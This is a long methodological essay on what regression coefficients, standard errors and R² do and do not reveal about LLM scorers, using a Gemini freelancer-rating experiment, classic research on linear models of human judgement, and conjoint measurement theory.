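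The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree on which quantity is worth knowing. Vote share is a meaningful quantity, as Bansak and colleagues argue, and their review of 82 articles shows that election researchers study it more than any other. But Abramson and colleagues are right that it can't support a statement about what most voters want. Bansak and colleagues add that typical conjoint data can't show what share of voters prefer an attribute, because each respondent makes too few choices.

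Most of this dispute disappears when there is only one scorer, because there is no majority of voters to misrepresent, but the coefficient still averages over profiles. If 40% of the profiles have B, the attribute that adds 2 points with B and subtracts 1 without it has a coefficient of +0.2, although it lowers the score of the other 60%. Unlike a survey respondent, an LLM can rate every profile, so a researcher with a complete grid can count the profiles where the attribute raises the score and report that share next to the coefficient.

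A coefficient for a hiring score describes the change in the expected score, not the change in the chance of making a shortlist. Bansak and colleagues draw the same distinction for elections, separating the effect on vote share from the effect on the probability of winning. A bonus of 0.07 points may make no difference to who is shortlisted from a varied group of applicants, but it may decide the shortlist when applicants are nearly identical.

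If a researcher uses an LLM to imitate many people, the AMCE averages over simulated people as well as profiles, so it can hide a divided electorate just as a human AMCE can. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) had five models repeat six published conjoint studies, each time in the role of an original participant and with the same profiles. The models sometimes reproduced the direction of the human effects, but they poorly reproduced the size of those effects and the differences between subgroups.

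### Standard errors for a complete grid

A standard error estimates how much a coefficient would vary if one repeated the study with a new random sample. In a survey, the sample consists of people. The sample is less obvious in the Malt experiment, where a nearly deterministic model scored every combination of attributes with every brief.

One source of variation is the randomness of the scorer's output. The three runs so rarely differed that the standard error from this source is at most about 0.0003 points for an attribute with three levels, such as the name. Compared with that error, even the coefficients of +0.002 for female names and +0.001 for Arabic names would probably be statistically significant, though they are far too small to matter.

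The textbook OLS formula instead gives a standard error of about 0.002, because it treats all the residuals as noise. But most of the residuals would be almost the same if one reran the experiment, so this standard error doesn't measure how much the coefficient would vary between runs either.

Hoffmann and colleagues instead clustered the standard errors by brief. Because every brief is paired with the same profiles, the clustered standard error for an attribute such as name or education is what one would get by estimating the coefficient separately for each of the 16 briefs and dividing the standard deviation of the 16 estimates by 4, the square root of 16. It therefore measures how much the attribute's effect differs from brief to brief.

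The coefficient for part-time availability (−0.09) is not significant, although the smaller coefficient for a bachelor's degree (−0.06) is. This may be because an effect that varies between briefs has a large standard error, and the paper reports that mismatches in working time mattered more for full-time briefs than for part-time ones. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemini ignored part-time availability, which may have mattered for some briefs and not for others.

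Sixteen briefs are also few clusters for this method. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend clustering only if there are enough clusters, and have in mind surveys with at least several hundred respondents. Molitor and colleagues explain that the precision of such tests depends on the number of clusters, not the number of rows. With 16 clusters, the usual approximation uses a t distribution with 15 degrees of freedom, so a coefficient must be 2.13 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. Even this is only a rule of thumb. The regression's roughly 19 coefficients cannot all be tested jointly, because 16 clusters allow at most 15 restrictions. Bootstrap methods designed for few clusters can improve the approximation for single coefficients.

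However, they don't make the briefs a random sample. The briefs form a complete grid too, so a repetition of the experiment would use the same ones. Even if we treat them as representing a larger population, they all have the same daily rate, industry and required skills, so the standard error doesn't show how much the coefficient would change for briefs that differ in these respects. It also doesn't cover changes to the prompt's wording or the order of attributes in the profile, which were held fixed as well.

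To get a standard error for such changes, a researcher has to sample them. They could write several dozen versions of the prompt and the briefs, fit the regression to each and report how much the coefficients vary. If the conclusion is about LLMs in general, they would also have to sample models. Hung and colleagues found that estimates were not stable across their five models, and a standard error from a single model cannot include that variation.

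## What R² measures

The coefficients of a surrogate model describe average effects, and R² measures how much of the variance in scores these effects account for together. R² is high when the scores are close to a weighted sum of the attributes across the profiles in the experiment. A high R² does not show that a scorer is additive, because a scorer that multiplies attributes, or requires several of them at once, can also produce scores close to a weighted sum.

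### Main effects, interactions and noise

Suppose the attributes X₁, …, Xₖ vary independently, as in a full factorial design, and let f be the expected score of a profile over repeated runs. One can split f into an overall mean, a main effect for each attribute, and interactions:

f = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the mean score of all profiles. The main effect fᵢ(xᵢ) is the mean score of the profiles with level xᵢ, minus f₀. The interaction fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the mean score of the profiles with both levels, minus f₀ and the two main effects. Interactions of three or more attributes are defined the same way.

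Each term after f₀ averages zero over each of its own attributes. Since the attributes are independent, it follows that no two terms are correlated, and their variances add up to the total:

Var(Y) = Σᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Vᵢⱼ + … + V(noise)

The noise term is the variance between repeated runs on the same profile. Statisticians call this decomposition functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). The ratio Vᵢ / Var(Y) is the first-order Sobol index of attribute i. An attribute's total index also includes every interaction involving it. In *Elicitation of Multiattribute Value Functions through High Dimensional Model Representations*, Beccacece, Borgonovo and colleagues use this kind of decomposition to look for interactions in people's preferences.

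The scores of the four candidates, 8, 7, 6 and 3, have a total variance of 3.5. The coefficient of −3 for experience gives a main effect of ±1.5, which contributes 2.25 to the variance. The coefficient of −2 for skills gives a main effect of ±1, which contributes 1. The remaining 0.25 comes from the interaction, which leaves residuals of ±0.5. R² is the main effects' share of the total variance, 3.25 / 3.5, or 0.93.

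This is the R² of the regression, and the match is not a coincidence. If every level has its own indicator, OLS can reproduce any main effect, however irregular, but no interaction. Its predictions are then f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ), and

R² = Σᵢ Vᵢ / Var(Y)

If an attribute enters the regression as a single number instead, OLS captures only the straight-line part of its main effect. R² can then be low even for a perfectly additive scorer.

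In the Malt experiment, R² only approximates the main-effect share of the raw attributes. The interaction within the remote-work mismatch adds about 0.01 to R², but the equation has no terms for the attributes of the brief alone. If Gemini scored all freelancers lower whenever the client was a large company, that main effect would count as unexplained.

### Multiplication and strict requirements

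Suppose a scorer multiplies two attributes, each of which takes the values 1 to 5 equally often. Each attribute has a mean of 3, a variance of 2 and a mean square of 11. The product has a mean of 9 and a mean square of 11 × 11 = 121, so its variance is 121 − 81 = 40.

Averaged over the second attribute, the score is three times the first, and the reverse also holds. Each attribute's main effect therefore has a variance of 9 × 2 = 18. The interaction is (x₁ − 3)(x₂ − 3), with a variance of 2 × 2 = 4. The main effects account for 36 of the total variance of 40, so R² is 0.90, the same as in the Malt experiment, although this scorer only multiplies.

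| First attribute | Second attribute | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 21 |

Raising the second attribute from 1 to 5 adds 4 points if the first attribute is 1, and 20 points if it is 5. The regression predicts a gain of 12 points in both cases. It also predicts the same score for a balanced candidate (3 and 3) as for a lopsided one (1 and 5), whose actual score is 4 points lower.

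The fit is good because the values are all positive and far from zero relative to their spread. For two such attributes with mean μ and variance σ², R² is 2μ² / (2μ² + σ²). The scorer still multiplies the attributes if their range changes, but R² rises to 0.96 if the values run from 3 to 7 and drops to 0 if they run from −2 to 2.

R² also depends on how yes-or-no attributes combine. Suppose a scorer gives 1 point to candidates who have both of two qualifications and 0 to everyone else. If half of the candidates have each qualification, independently of the other, a quarter of them get the point and the variance of the scores is 3/16. The two main effects each contribute 1/16 to that variance, for a total of 2/16, so R² is 2/3. If the scorer instead gives the point to candidates with exactly one qualification, having the first raises the score of candidates who lack the second and lowers the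 score of those who have it. These effects cancel, so both main effects and R² are zero.

These figures change with the share of candidates who have each qualification.

| Share with each qualification | R², both required | R², exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.78 |

When most candidates have both qualifications, an additive equation closely fits a rule that requires both. Most candidates who fail lack only one qualification, so the data contain few cases where the equation could be badly wrong. A rule that awards the point for having exactly one qualification reaches an R² of 0.78 for a similar reason. When 90% of candidates have each qualification, a candidate who lacks one usually has the other and earns the point, so the regression gives each qualification a negative coefficient.

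An R² of 0.90 rules out some scorers. For example, if a scorer passed only candidates who had all five required qualifications, and each qualification was independent and held by half of the candidates, R² would be only 5/31, or about 0.16. But which scorers an R² of 0.90 rules out depends on the mix of profiles.

### How R² depends on the range of candidates

R² compares the errors with the spread of the scores, so it increases when candidates' scores differ more, even if the errors stay the same. In the Malt experiment, most of the spread comes from experience. Its three levels contribute −2.25, 0 and +0.07 points, each for a third of the profiles, and the variance of these contributions is about 1.16. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, so their total variance is 1.69. With an R² of 0.90, the equation accounts for 1.52 of that variance, of which about 1.16 comes from experience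 and 0.36 from all the other attributes. The remaining 0.17 is unexplained.

If the experiment had left out the candidates with 1 year of experience, only the 0.07-point difference between 5 and 9 years would remain, with a variance of about 0.001.

| Variance | All profiles | Without 1-year profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 1.16 | 0.00 |
| Other attributes | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Unexplained | 0.17 | 0.17 |
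| Total | 1.69 | 0.53 |
| R² | 0.90 | 0.68 |

If inexperienced candidates were left out, R² would fall to about 0.68, even though Gemini's scores for the remaining profiles would not change. This estimate is rough, because rounding in the published standard deviation alone allows values from about 0.61 to 0.73, and because the calculation assumes that the unexplained variance stays the same. R² would fall less if Gemini's departures from additivity mainly concern inexperienced candidates, since leaving them out would also remove some of the errors. Malt could find the actual value by refitting the regression to the scores it already has.

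Adding very weak candidates would instead raise R². If half of the profiles belonged to people who cannot program, and Gemini scored each of them 4 points lower, the variance of the scores would increase by 4. With the same errors, R² would rise from 0.90 to 0.97.

Comparisons of R² between experiments are hard to interpret. Hoffmann and colleagues found an R² of 0.90 for developers and 0.865 for writers of website texts. The lower value for writers could mean that Gemini was less additive when it scored them, or that their scores were less spread out. The typical error in points would be a better basis for comparison.

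### The noise ceiling

If a scorer gives the same profile different scores on different runs, no surrogate can predict the differences from the attributes. Noise therefore limits R² for any model, including one with every possible interaction:

highest possible R² = 1 − V(noise) / Var(Y)

To estimate this ceiling, a researcher scores each profile several times and averages the variance within profiles. If the regression uses the mean of r independent runs, the noise variance is this average divided by r. Suppose a scorer is additive, its main effects have a total variance of 1, and the noise in a single run also has a variance of 1. A regression on single runs gives an R² of 0.5, and one on the means of nine runs gives 0.9. The R² of 0.5 is not evidence of interactions, because the ceiling for single runs is also 0.5.

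In the Malt experiment, the three runs differed in 2.48% of pairs, by at most 1 point. The variance of three such scores is at most 1/3, which occurs when two agree and the third is 1 point away. The average variance within pairs is therefore at most 0.0248 / 3, or about 0.008, and the noise variance of the three-run mean is at most 0.003. This is less than 0.2% of the total variance, so the ceiling on R² is about 0.998.

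Nearly all of the unexplained 10% is therefore systematic. Gemini would deviate from the equation in the same way if it scored the same profiles again. This estimate covers only repetitions of an identical prompt. Scores would probably vary more if the prompt were reworded, and a researcher who wanted weights that hold across wordings would count that variation as noise too.

Not all systematic deviations reflect how Gemini weighs attributes. For example, if it gave only whole-number scores, rounding could add a variance of about 1/12, or 0.08, which is about half of the unexplained 0.17. The decomposition would count this as interaction even if the unrounded score were perfectly additive, because a small penalty lowers the rounded score only if the other attributes have already brought the candidate close to a threshold.

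The typical error is the square root of 0.17, or about 0.4 points. This is larger than the penalty for close skills (0.3) and about seven times the penalty for a bachelor's degree (0.06). The regression can still estimate such small effects precisely because it averages over thousands of profiles, but its predictions for individual candidates are much less precise.

The predicted gap between two unrelated profiles combines the errors of both predictions, so it is typically off by about 0.6 points. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, the equation puts the two candidates in the wrong order about 30% of the time when the predicted gap is 0.3 points, and about 6% of the time when it is 0.9. An equation with an R² of 0.90 can therefore separate strong candidates from weak ones but still be unreliable for choosing among similar ones.

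### Warnings from research on human judgement

Psychologists who fitted linear models to human judges ran into the same problem decades ago. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an experiment that Yntema and Torgerson published in 1961. They showed people ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and greyness, and gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its values on the three dimensions. The formula consists entirely of products, but the best linear model had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. For OLS, R² is the square of this correlation, so it was about 0.94. The variance decomposition gives nearly the same result, assuming each dimension takes the values 1 to 5 independently. The main effects then have a variance of 216 and the interactions 12, so R² is 0.947.

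In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) invented a data set in which even the direction of an effect changes. A clinician uses two test scores to rate how neurotic patients are. If the first score is 1, raising the second from 1 to 3 raises the rating from 15 to 25. If the first score is 8, the same change lowers the rating from 36 to 32. The data contain no noise, and the linear model has a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings, or an R² of 0.865. Its coefficient for the second test is positive, so it gets the direction of that test's effect wrong for every patient who scores 7 or 8 on the first test.

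Birnbaum mainly criticized the use of correlations to choose between theories. According to Birnbaum, Einhorn had compared a linear and a multiplicative model of how people rate jobs, and the multiplicative model had the higher correlation for 32 of 37 people. Goldberg had compared the same kinds of model on 29 clinicians, and the linear model had the higher correlation for all of them. Birnbaum invented ratings of patients that follow a product exactly, yet Einhorn's multiplicative model has a correlation of only 0.899 with them, lower than the linear model's 0.93. Einhorn's method takes the test scores as given and doesn't allow for a shifted zero point.

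A second invented data set could lead to the opposite mistake, because a multiplicative model fits better even though the ratings are perfectly additive. Each attribute takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each doubling adds one point to the rating. A linear model that uses these numbers directly has a correlation of 0.933, compared with 0.998 for the multiplicative model. Using a separate indicator for each level would fix this by raising the additive model's R² to 1. It would not help with the ratings of patients, where the main effects are already straight lines and all the error comes from the interaction. The Malt regression codes the levels separately, so it rules out the second mistake but not the first.

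Correlations can be just as misleading with real data. In five experiments whose results clearly departed from additivity, the predictions of additive models still correlated with the data at 0.964 to 0.9997. Norman Anderson and James Shanteau criticized the use of such correlations as evidence of additivity in *Weak inference with linear models* (1977). Birnbaum (1976) objected that much earlier research had used the additive model "both as a theory and a statistical device", which made it hard to draw theoretical conclusions from the results.

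Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, explains why linear models fit so often. Psychologists usually study attributes that point in one direction, which Dawes calls conditionally monotone relationships. For instance, a higher test score makes success at graduate school more likely whatever the applicant's other scores are. In computer simulations with Len Rorer, he found that linear models closely approximated a variety of nonlinear rules with this property. The property doesn't guarantee a close approximation, as the conditionally monotone rule with five required qualifications shows. But most attributes of job candidates also point in one direction, so we should expect a fairly high R² before seeing any data.

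Dawes also considers measurement error. Random error in the judgements lowers the correlation but leaves the relative weights the same on average. Random error in measuring the attributes blurs sharp thresholds. Dawes and Mark Gold simulated a rule that requires a minimum on each of two attributes, and found that the boundary between acceptance and rejection came closer to a straight line as the error grew. Error in the attributes doesn't explain the fit in the Malt experiment, because the researchers set the attributes themselves and knew them exactly.

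Dawes developed this argument further with Bernard Corrigan in 1974. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1976) summarises it as the claim that the apparent linearity of human judges may be a property of linear models and not of the judges. The apparent linearity of LLM scorers may likewise be a property of the linear models and not of the scorers.

A linear model can fit judgements perfectly without revealing which rule produced them. In *Cue Utilization in a Numerical Prediction Task*, Lichtenstein, Earle and Slovic (1974) asked people to predict a number from two independent cues. A regression model fitted adequately, but a closer analysis suggested that most people worked out a cautious prediction from each cue and then averaged the two. The best strategy for independent cues is to add the two predictions' deviations from the mean. Both strategies are weighted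 sums, and averaging only halves the distance from the mean, so a regression fits either one with an R² of 1. Averaging also halves the coefficients, but one can recognise this only by knowing what size to expect. Profiles with a missing cue can also separate the strategies, because adding a modest strength to an outstanding one raises a sum but lowers an average. Every profile in the Malt experiment states every attribute, so one can't use the scores to distinguish adding from averaging.

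### When an approximation is enough

Dawes did not regard the good fit of linear models as a problem, because he wanted to predict outcomes such as success at graduate school. The true relationships "need not be linear for linear models to work", only close enough to linear. He also defended correlation as a measure of a model's success, arguing that most social choices involve selecting the best of several options and that a correlation reflects how well a model ranks them.

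This is a good reply for some uses of a surrogate. If Malt wants to forecast how the average score would change when more experienced freelancers join, a small error for each candidate hardly matters. In the multiplication example, the regression correctly ranks the candidate with 5 on both attributes first, although its prediction for that candidate is 4 points off.

The reply doesn't help someone who wants to explain an individual score. If a rejected candidate asks how much better skills would have helped, the average effect can be far from the right answer, as the gains of 4 and 20 points show. The reply also doesn't support a claim about how the scorer combines attributes, because that depends on the form of the rule, not the size of the errors. A typical error of 0.4 points may be harmless if the errors are spread evenly over all profiles, but not if 4% of the profiles are off by 2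 points and the rest are exact, which gives the same typical error. A researcher can check how the errors are distributed by listing the largest residuals and looking for attributes that those profiles share.

### Prediction on new cases

R² on the data used for fitting can overstate how well a regression predicts held-out data, because a regression with many coefficients can fit noise. If the scores are pure normal noise, a regression with k coefficients besides the intercept has an expected R² of k / (n − 1) on n profiles. With 19 such coefficients and 39 profiles, this is 0.5, even though the equation has no predictive value. On held-out data, R² is negative if the equation predicts the scores less accurately than their mean does.

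Overfitting of this kind is negligible in the Malt experiment, which has about 19 coefficients and thousands of profiles. An equation fitted to a random half of the profiles would almost certainly predict the scores of the other half with an R² close to 0.90. But this test covers only new combinations from the same grid, so it can't show how well the equation predicts scores for 3 years of experience, a different programming language or a résumé in free text.

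R² on new data also depends on the mix of candidates, so it can fall even if the typical error stays the same. Someone who compared only the R² values might wrongly conclude that the equation had become less accurate.

### Agreement with correct judgements

R² measures how well the surrogate matches the scorer, not how accurate the scorer is. If a scorer gave each candidate one point per letter of their name, a regression of its scores on name length would have an R² of 1. The freelancers in the Malt experiment are invented, so there is no record of good or bad work to check the scores against.

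The surrogate can be more accurate than the scorer it imitates. Dawes describes a study in which 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 graduate students in psychology from ten measures such as test scores and peer ratings. The students' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while linear models fitted to their predictions reached 0.50. Models with random weights, constrained only to have the right signs, reached 0.51, so the success of the fitted models was not evidence that the judges had good weights. This casts doubt on the usual explanation, which was that a linear model keeps the judge's policy and removes the judge's inconsistency.

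Libby's study of bank loan officers at first gave a different result. The officers correctly classified 74% of firms as solvent or heading for bankruptcy, while linear models of the officers correctly classified 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some very skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, and 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they imitated. So whether a surrogate is more accurate than its scorer can depend on how the researcher codes the attributes.

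The argument from inconsistency hardly applies to Gemini, which gave nearly the same scores every time. Replacing Gemini with its own regression equation would remove its systematic reactions to particular combinations of attributes. That would improve the scores if those reactions are mistakes and make them worse if they reflect something real about the candidates. To find out, Malt would have to compare both sets of scores with the results of actual projects.

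## What it means for a scorer to be additive

A scorer that multiplies two attributes can reach an R² of 0.90, so additivity needs a definition that does not depend on how well a regression fits. A scorer is additive if its expected score over repeated runs has the form

f(x₁, …, xₖ) = c + u₁(x₁) + … + uₖ(xₖ)

where c is a constant and each u depends on only one attribute. Changing one attribute then changes the score by the same amount, whatever the other attributes are. To check this for two attributes, take levels a and a′ of the first and b and b′ of the second, and keep everything else fixed. For an additive scorer,

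f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′) = 0

Statisticians call the left side the interaction contrast. For the four candidates who scored 8, 7, 6 and 3, it is 8 − 6 − 7 + 3 = −2, which is also the coefficient of the product term in the equation that reproduced their scores.

Two weaknesses can lower a score more together than either does alone, even if they don't interact. If short experience lowers a candidate's score by 2 points and unsuitable skills lower it by 1, a candidate with both loses 3, which is just the sum of the two effects. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM GerryMandering* that some bias audits overlook this and report an interaction between two identities when people with both are treated worse than people with either one. Rahul and colleagues built 150 synthetic datasets in which identities had only additive effects. With a common significance test,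 the audits' criterion still flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations in each dataset.

### Additive and linear

A scorer is linear in an attribute if each extra unit has the same effect, so that u(x) is a constant times x. An additive scorer need not be linear. In the invented scores below, the effect of the daily rate follows an inverted U, like the one in the Malt experiment, but the scorer is perfectly additive.

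| Experience | €300 | €350 | €400 | €450 | €500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 1 year | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Plotted against the rate, these scores form two curves that are always 2 points apart. For an additive scorer, such curves are parallel, whatever their shape. A scorer that multiplies two attributes is not additive. If one attribute is fixed, the graph of the score against the other is a straight line, but its slope depends on the fixed value, so the lines for different values are not parallel.

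The term "linear regression" can obscure the difference between additivity and linearity, because "linear" here means linear in the coefficients. The Malt regression codes each level separately, so it tests whether contributions add up without requiring them to follow straight lines.

Additivity also depends on how the researcher defines the attributes. Every brief in the Malt experiment offered €400. If the offers had varied and Gemini had given higher scores to rates close to the offer, the best rate would have changed with the offer, and the scores would have been additive in the gap between the two amounts but not in the amounts themselves. Combining attributes can hide an interaction. Malt's reputation attribute merges the number of completed projects with the badge and gives each of the five combinations its own level. If a badge raised the score more for someone with one project than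 for someone with five, the regression would fit this exactly, and R² would not fall.

### Changes in size and changes in sign

Some interactions change the size of an effect, while others reverse its direction. The subgroup regressions of Hoffmann and colleagues contain both. Adding a group's baseline effect to its interaction with experience gives the following effects on the score.

| Candidate | Bachelor's instead of master's | Arabic instead of European male name |
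|---|---|---|
| Matches the brief perfectly | about −0.10 | −0.026 |
| Same, but with 1 year of experience | about −0.03 | +0.045 |

A bachelor's degree is a disadvantage in both rows, but a smaller one for inexperienced candidates. The effect of an Arabic name changes sign between the rows.

When attributes have two levels each, one attribute has two effects, one at each level of the other attribute. These effects have opposite signs if half the difference between them is larger than the absolute value of their average. Reversals therefore happen most easily for attributes with a small average effect, such as names. Experience has an average penalty of 2.25 points, so its two effects would have to differ by more than 4.5 points, which would be a very large interaction. Reversals can coexist with a high R² because they often involve attributes that contribute little to the variance.

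### Additive on which scale?

Taking logarithms makes the product rule additive, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. If each of two attributes can be 1 or 5, the possible products are 1, 5, 5 and 25. Their logarithms to base 5 are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so raising either attribute from 1 to 5 adds 1, whatever the value of the other. The candidates keep their order, since a larger product has a larger logarithm. A transformation that preserves order is called monotone.

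The scores 8, 7, 6 and 3 can be made additive just as easily. A transformation that changes the 3 to a 5 and keeps the other scores the same gives the additive scores from the original example. If the scores are used only to rank candidates, the two versions are interchangeable.

Transforming additive scores can also create an interaction. Suppose we read the additive scores 8, 7, 6 and 5 as hiring probabilities of 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, as the Malt prompt suggests, and convert them to log-odds. Unsuitable skills then lower the log-odds by 0.54 at 5 years of experience and by 0.41 at 1 year. Points and log-odds are both reasonable scales for a probability, so the claim that Gemini is "largely additive" should specify that it refers to points out of ten.

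No monotone transformation can remove a reversal. Suppose suitable skills raise the score from 7 to 8 for experienced candidates but lower it from 6 to 5 for inexperienced ones. A transformation that keeps the four scores in the same order leaves the first change a gain and the second a loss, so the two changes can't be equal, as additivity requires.

Loftus (1978) made this distinction for memory research in *On interpretation of interactions*. In his hypothetical experiment, people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the share of correct answers falls faster in one of them. That share is only an indicator of how much information remains in memory, so whether people also forget faster in that condition depends on how the two are related. Loftus draws four possible curves for this relation. With two of them, forgetting is faster in that condition, with the third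 it is equally fast in both, and with the fourth it is slower. If we know only that the relation is monotone, we can interpret only interactions that cross over.

Whether a crossover is visible on a graph can depend on which attribute is on the horizontal axis. In the skills example, with skills on the horizontal axis, the lines for the two experience groups slope in opposite directions but don't meet. With experience on that axis, the lines for suitable and unsuitable skills cross. Loftus counts an interaction as a crossover if the lines touch in either version.

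Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012), in *On the Interpretation of Removable Interactions*, call crossover interactions nonremovable and all others removable. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, write that a removable interaction may be two additive effects recorded with a non-linear measure.

Loftus shows that if a measure compresses high values, an interaction in which effects grow towards the top of the scale must also exist in the underlying quantity. The bachelor's penalty has this pattern, because it is larger for strong candidates. So if Gemini only compressed high scores, the underlying interaction would be real and larger than the published one. But if Gemini compressed low scores, an additive judgement could produce the same pattern.

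The reversal for Arabic names cannot be explained this way. If an Arabic name raised every candidate's underlying score by the same small amount, a monotone scale could shrink this advantage to zero but not turn it into a disadvantage. However, the estimates are only hundredths of a point, and uncertainty about which profiles the experiment included affects interactions this small.

### Cut-offs and rounding

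A scale from 0 to 10 creates interactions when scores would otherwise fall outside it. Suppose a candidate starts at 7, and 5 years of experience and a badge are each worth 2 points. The four sums are 7, 9, 9 and 11, but the scorer has to give 10 instead of 11. The badge therefore adds 2 points for inexperienced candidates and only 1 for experienced ones. The regression estimate is the average, 1.5, which is lower than the underlying effect of 2.

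How often this happens depends on how many candidates are near the end of the scale. In an extreme example, *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 answers to mathematics, science, coding and other tasks on twelve scales. The highest grade was the most common on ten of the scales, and on a scale from 1 to 2 it made up 82% of grades. Many of the answers may have deserved the highest grade, but when a good answer and a better one both receive it, the grades don't show which is better.

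In the Malt experiment, the scores stayed between 3 and 9, so none were cut off at the ends of the scale. Gemini might still compress scores near the ends. This probably doesn't explain why 9 years of experience earned a bonus of only 0.07, because the bonus is an average over all candidates, most of whom scored well below 9. If a ceiling were responsible, weak candidates would get a clearly larger bonus than strong ones, which could be checked in the Malt data.

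One remedy is a Tobit model, which assumes that the underlying score is an unlimited weighted sum plus normally distributed error, and treats a score at either end of the scale as "this value or beyond". *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised AI scenarios change people's policy attitudes, compares it with OLS. In one experiment, the scenarios raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points on all seven attitude questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the OLS ones. In another, fewer than 1% of answers to a question about a research budget were at the top, and the estimate barely changed (0.13 instead of 0.12). For an LLM scorer, a Tobit model can show that the data are compatible with an additive judgement whose scores are cut off at the ends, but it can't prove that the judgement is additive, because it assumes this from the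 start.

Economists have the same problem with difference-in-differences, which estimates an interaction contrast by comparing the change in one group with the change in another. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, consider the method problematic for outcomes with limited values. For outcomes that can't be negative, they recommend a Poisson model, in which effects add on a logarithmic scale.

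Rounding creates interactions even in the middle of the scale. In an example from Rahul and colleagues, the underlying score is 2.2 and each of two attributes adds 0.2. A candidate with only one of the attributes reaches 2.4 and still gets a 2, while a candidate with both reaches 2.6 and gets a 3, so neither attribute affects the reported score without the other.

Rahul and colleagues also measured the effect of rounding by simulating answers from additive effects and noise, then rounding them to the categories of four- and five-point questionnaires. Between 660 and 724 of the 738 combinations then departed from additivity, though only about three per dataset departed enough that the test could be expected to detect them. The test is meant to raise a false alarm in 5% of datasets. After rounding, it did so in 20% if those three or so combinations are excluded, and in 40% if every flag counts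 as false, as the pre-registration literally requires. In a control, they kept the coarse, rounded noise but made the expected answers additive again, and the rate fell to between 3% and 6.5%. The test was therefore detecting real interactions that rounding had introduced.

A pass mark rounds every score to one of two values, pass or fail. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges score texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, and sometimes included a low score from an earlier evaluation. The earlier score lowered Llama-3.2-3B's ratings by 0.25 points on average and Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.23, but the share of texts that passed fell by 3 percentage points for Llama and 9 for Qwen. The effect on passing depends on how many scores are just above the mark, so a scorer that is additive in points is generally not additive in its pass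 rate.

A judge can also shorten a scale by avoiding part of it. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, compared two LLM judges. The second judge rarely gave a 0, possibly because it applied one clause of the rubric too broadly, and its mean score for the control condition was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the first judge. Every pre-registered test subtracted a control score from a treatment score, so many effects shrank and some changed sign. In one set of 24 tests, the number of significant results fell from 22 to 12. But the two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

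### What the order of candidates reveals

Duncan Luce and John Tukey's theory of conjoint measurement (1964) uses only the order of the scores. The question is whether any monotone transformation would make the scores additive, or equivalently, whether one can assign a number to each level of each attribute so that the sums put the candidates in the observed order.

The first condition is independence, which means that the order of an attribute's levels must not depend on the other attributes. If a candidate with close skills scores higher than one with distant skills when both have 1 year of experience, they must also do so when both have 5 or 9 years. A reversal violates independence, so no transformation can remove it.

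Independence is not enough for larger tables. In the following one, more experience and better skills always raise the score.

| Experience | Distant skills | Close skills | Matching skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 years | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 years | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Suppose an additive scale exists, with contributions e₁, e₅ and e₉ for experience and d, c and m for distant, close and matching skills. Two comparisons in the table give

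- e₁ + c > e₅ + d (because 3 > 2)
- e₅ + m > e₉ + c (because 8 > 7)

If we add the two inequalities, e₅ and c cancel, leaving e₁ + m > e₉ + d. An additive scorer would therefore score a candidate with 1 year and matching skills above one with 9 years and distant skills. In the table, the first scores 5 and the second scores 6, so no additive scale fits these scores. The requirement that such comparisons agree is called double cancellation.

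Swapping the 5 and the 6 removes the contradiction. Adding contributions of 0, 1 and 4 for the three levels of experience to 0, 2 and 5.5 for the three levels of skills then puts all nine candidates in the right order.

The original table contains no reversal, yet its interactions are not removable. The rule that only crossovers are nonremovable holds when each attribute has two levels, as in Loftus's examples, but not for larger tables.

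Double cancellation excludes far fewer orderings than independence does. Nine candidates can be ranked without ties in 362,880 ways. If more experience and better skills must always help, 42 of these remain. Double cancellation excludes another 6, and the remaining 36 all have an additive scale. Larger tables have further conditions of the same kind, with longer chains of comparisons.

With three or more attributes, independence also means that the trade-off between two attributes doesn't depend on the level of a third. If a candidate with 5 years of experience and distant skills beats one with 1 year and matching skills when both charge €400, the first must also win when both charge €500. If attributes vary finely enough that any difference on one can be offset by a difference on another, a ranking that meets Luce and Tukey's conditions is enough to determine the attributes' numerical contributions,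 apart from the choice of unit and zero points. A ranking from the Malt experiment, which has two to five levels per attribute, would only narrow the contributions to a range.

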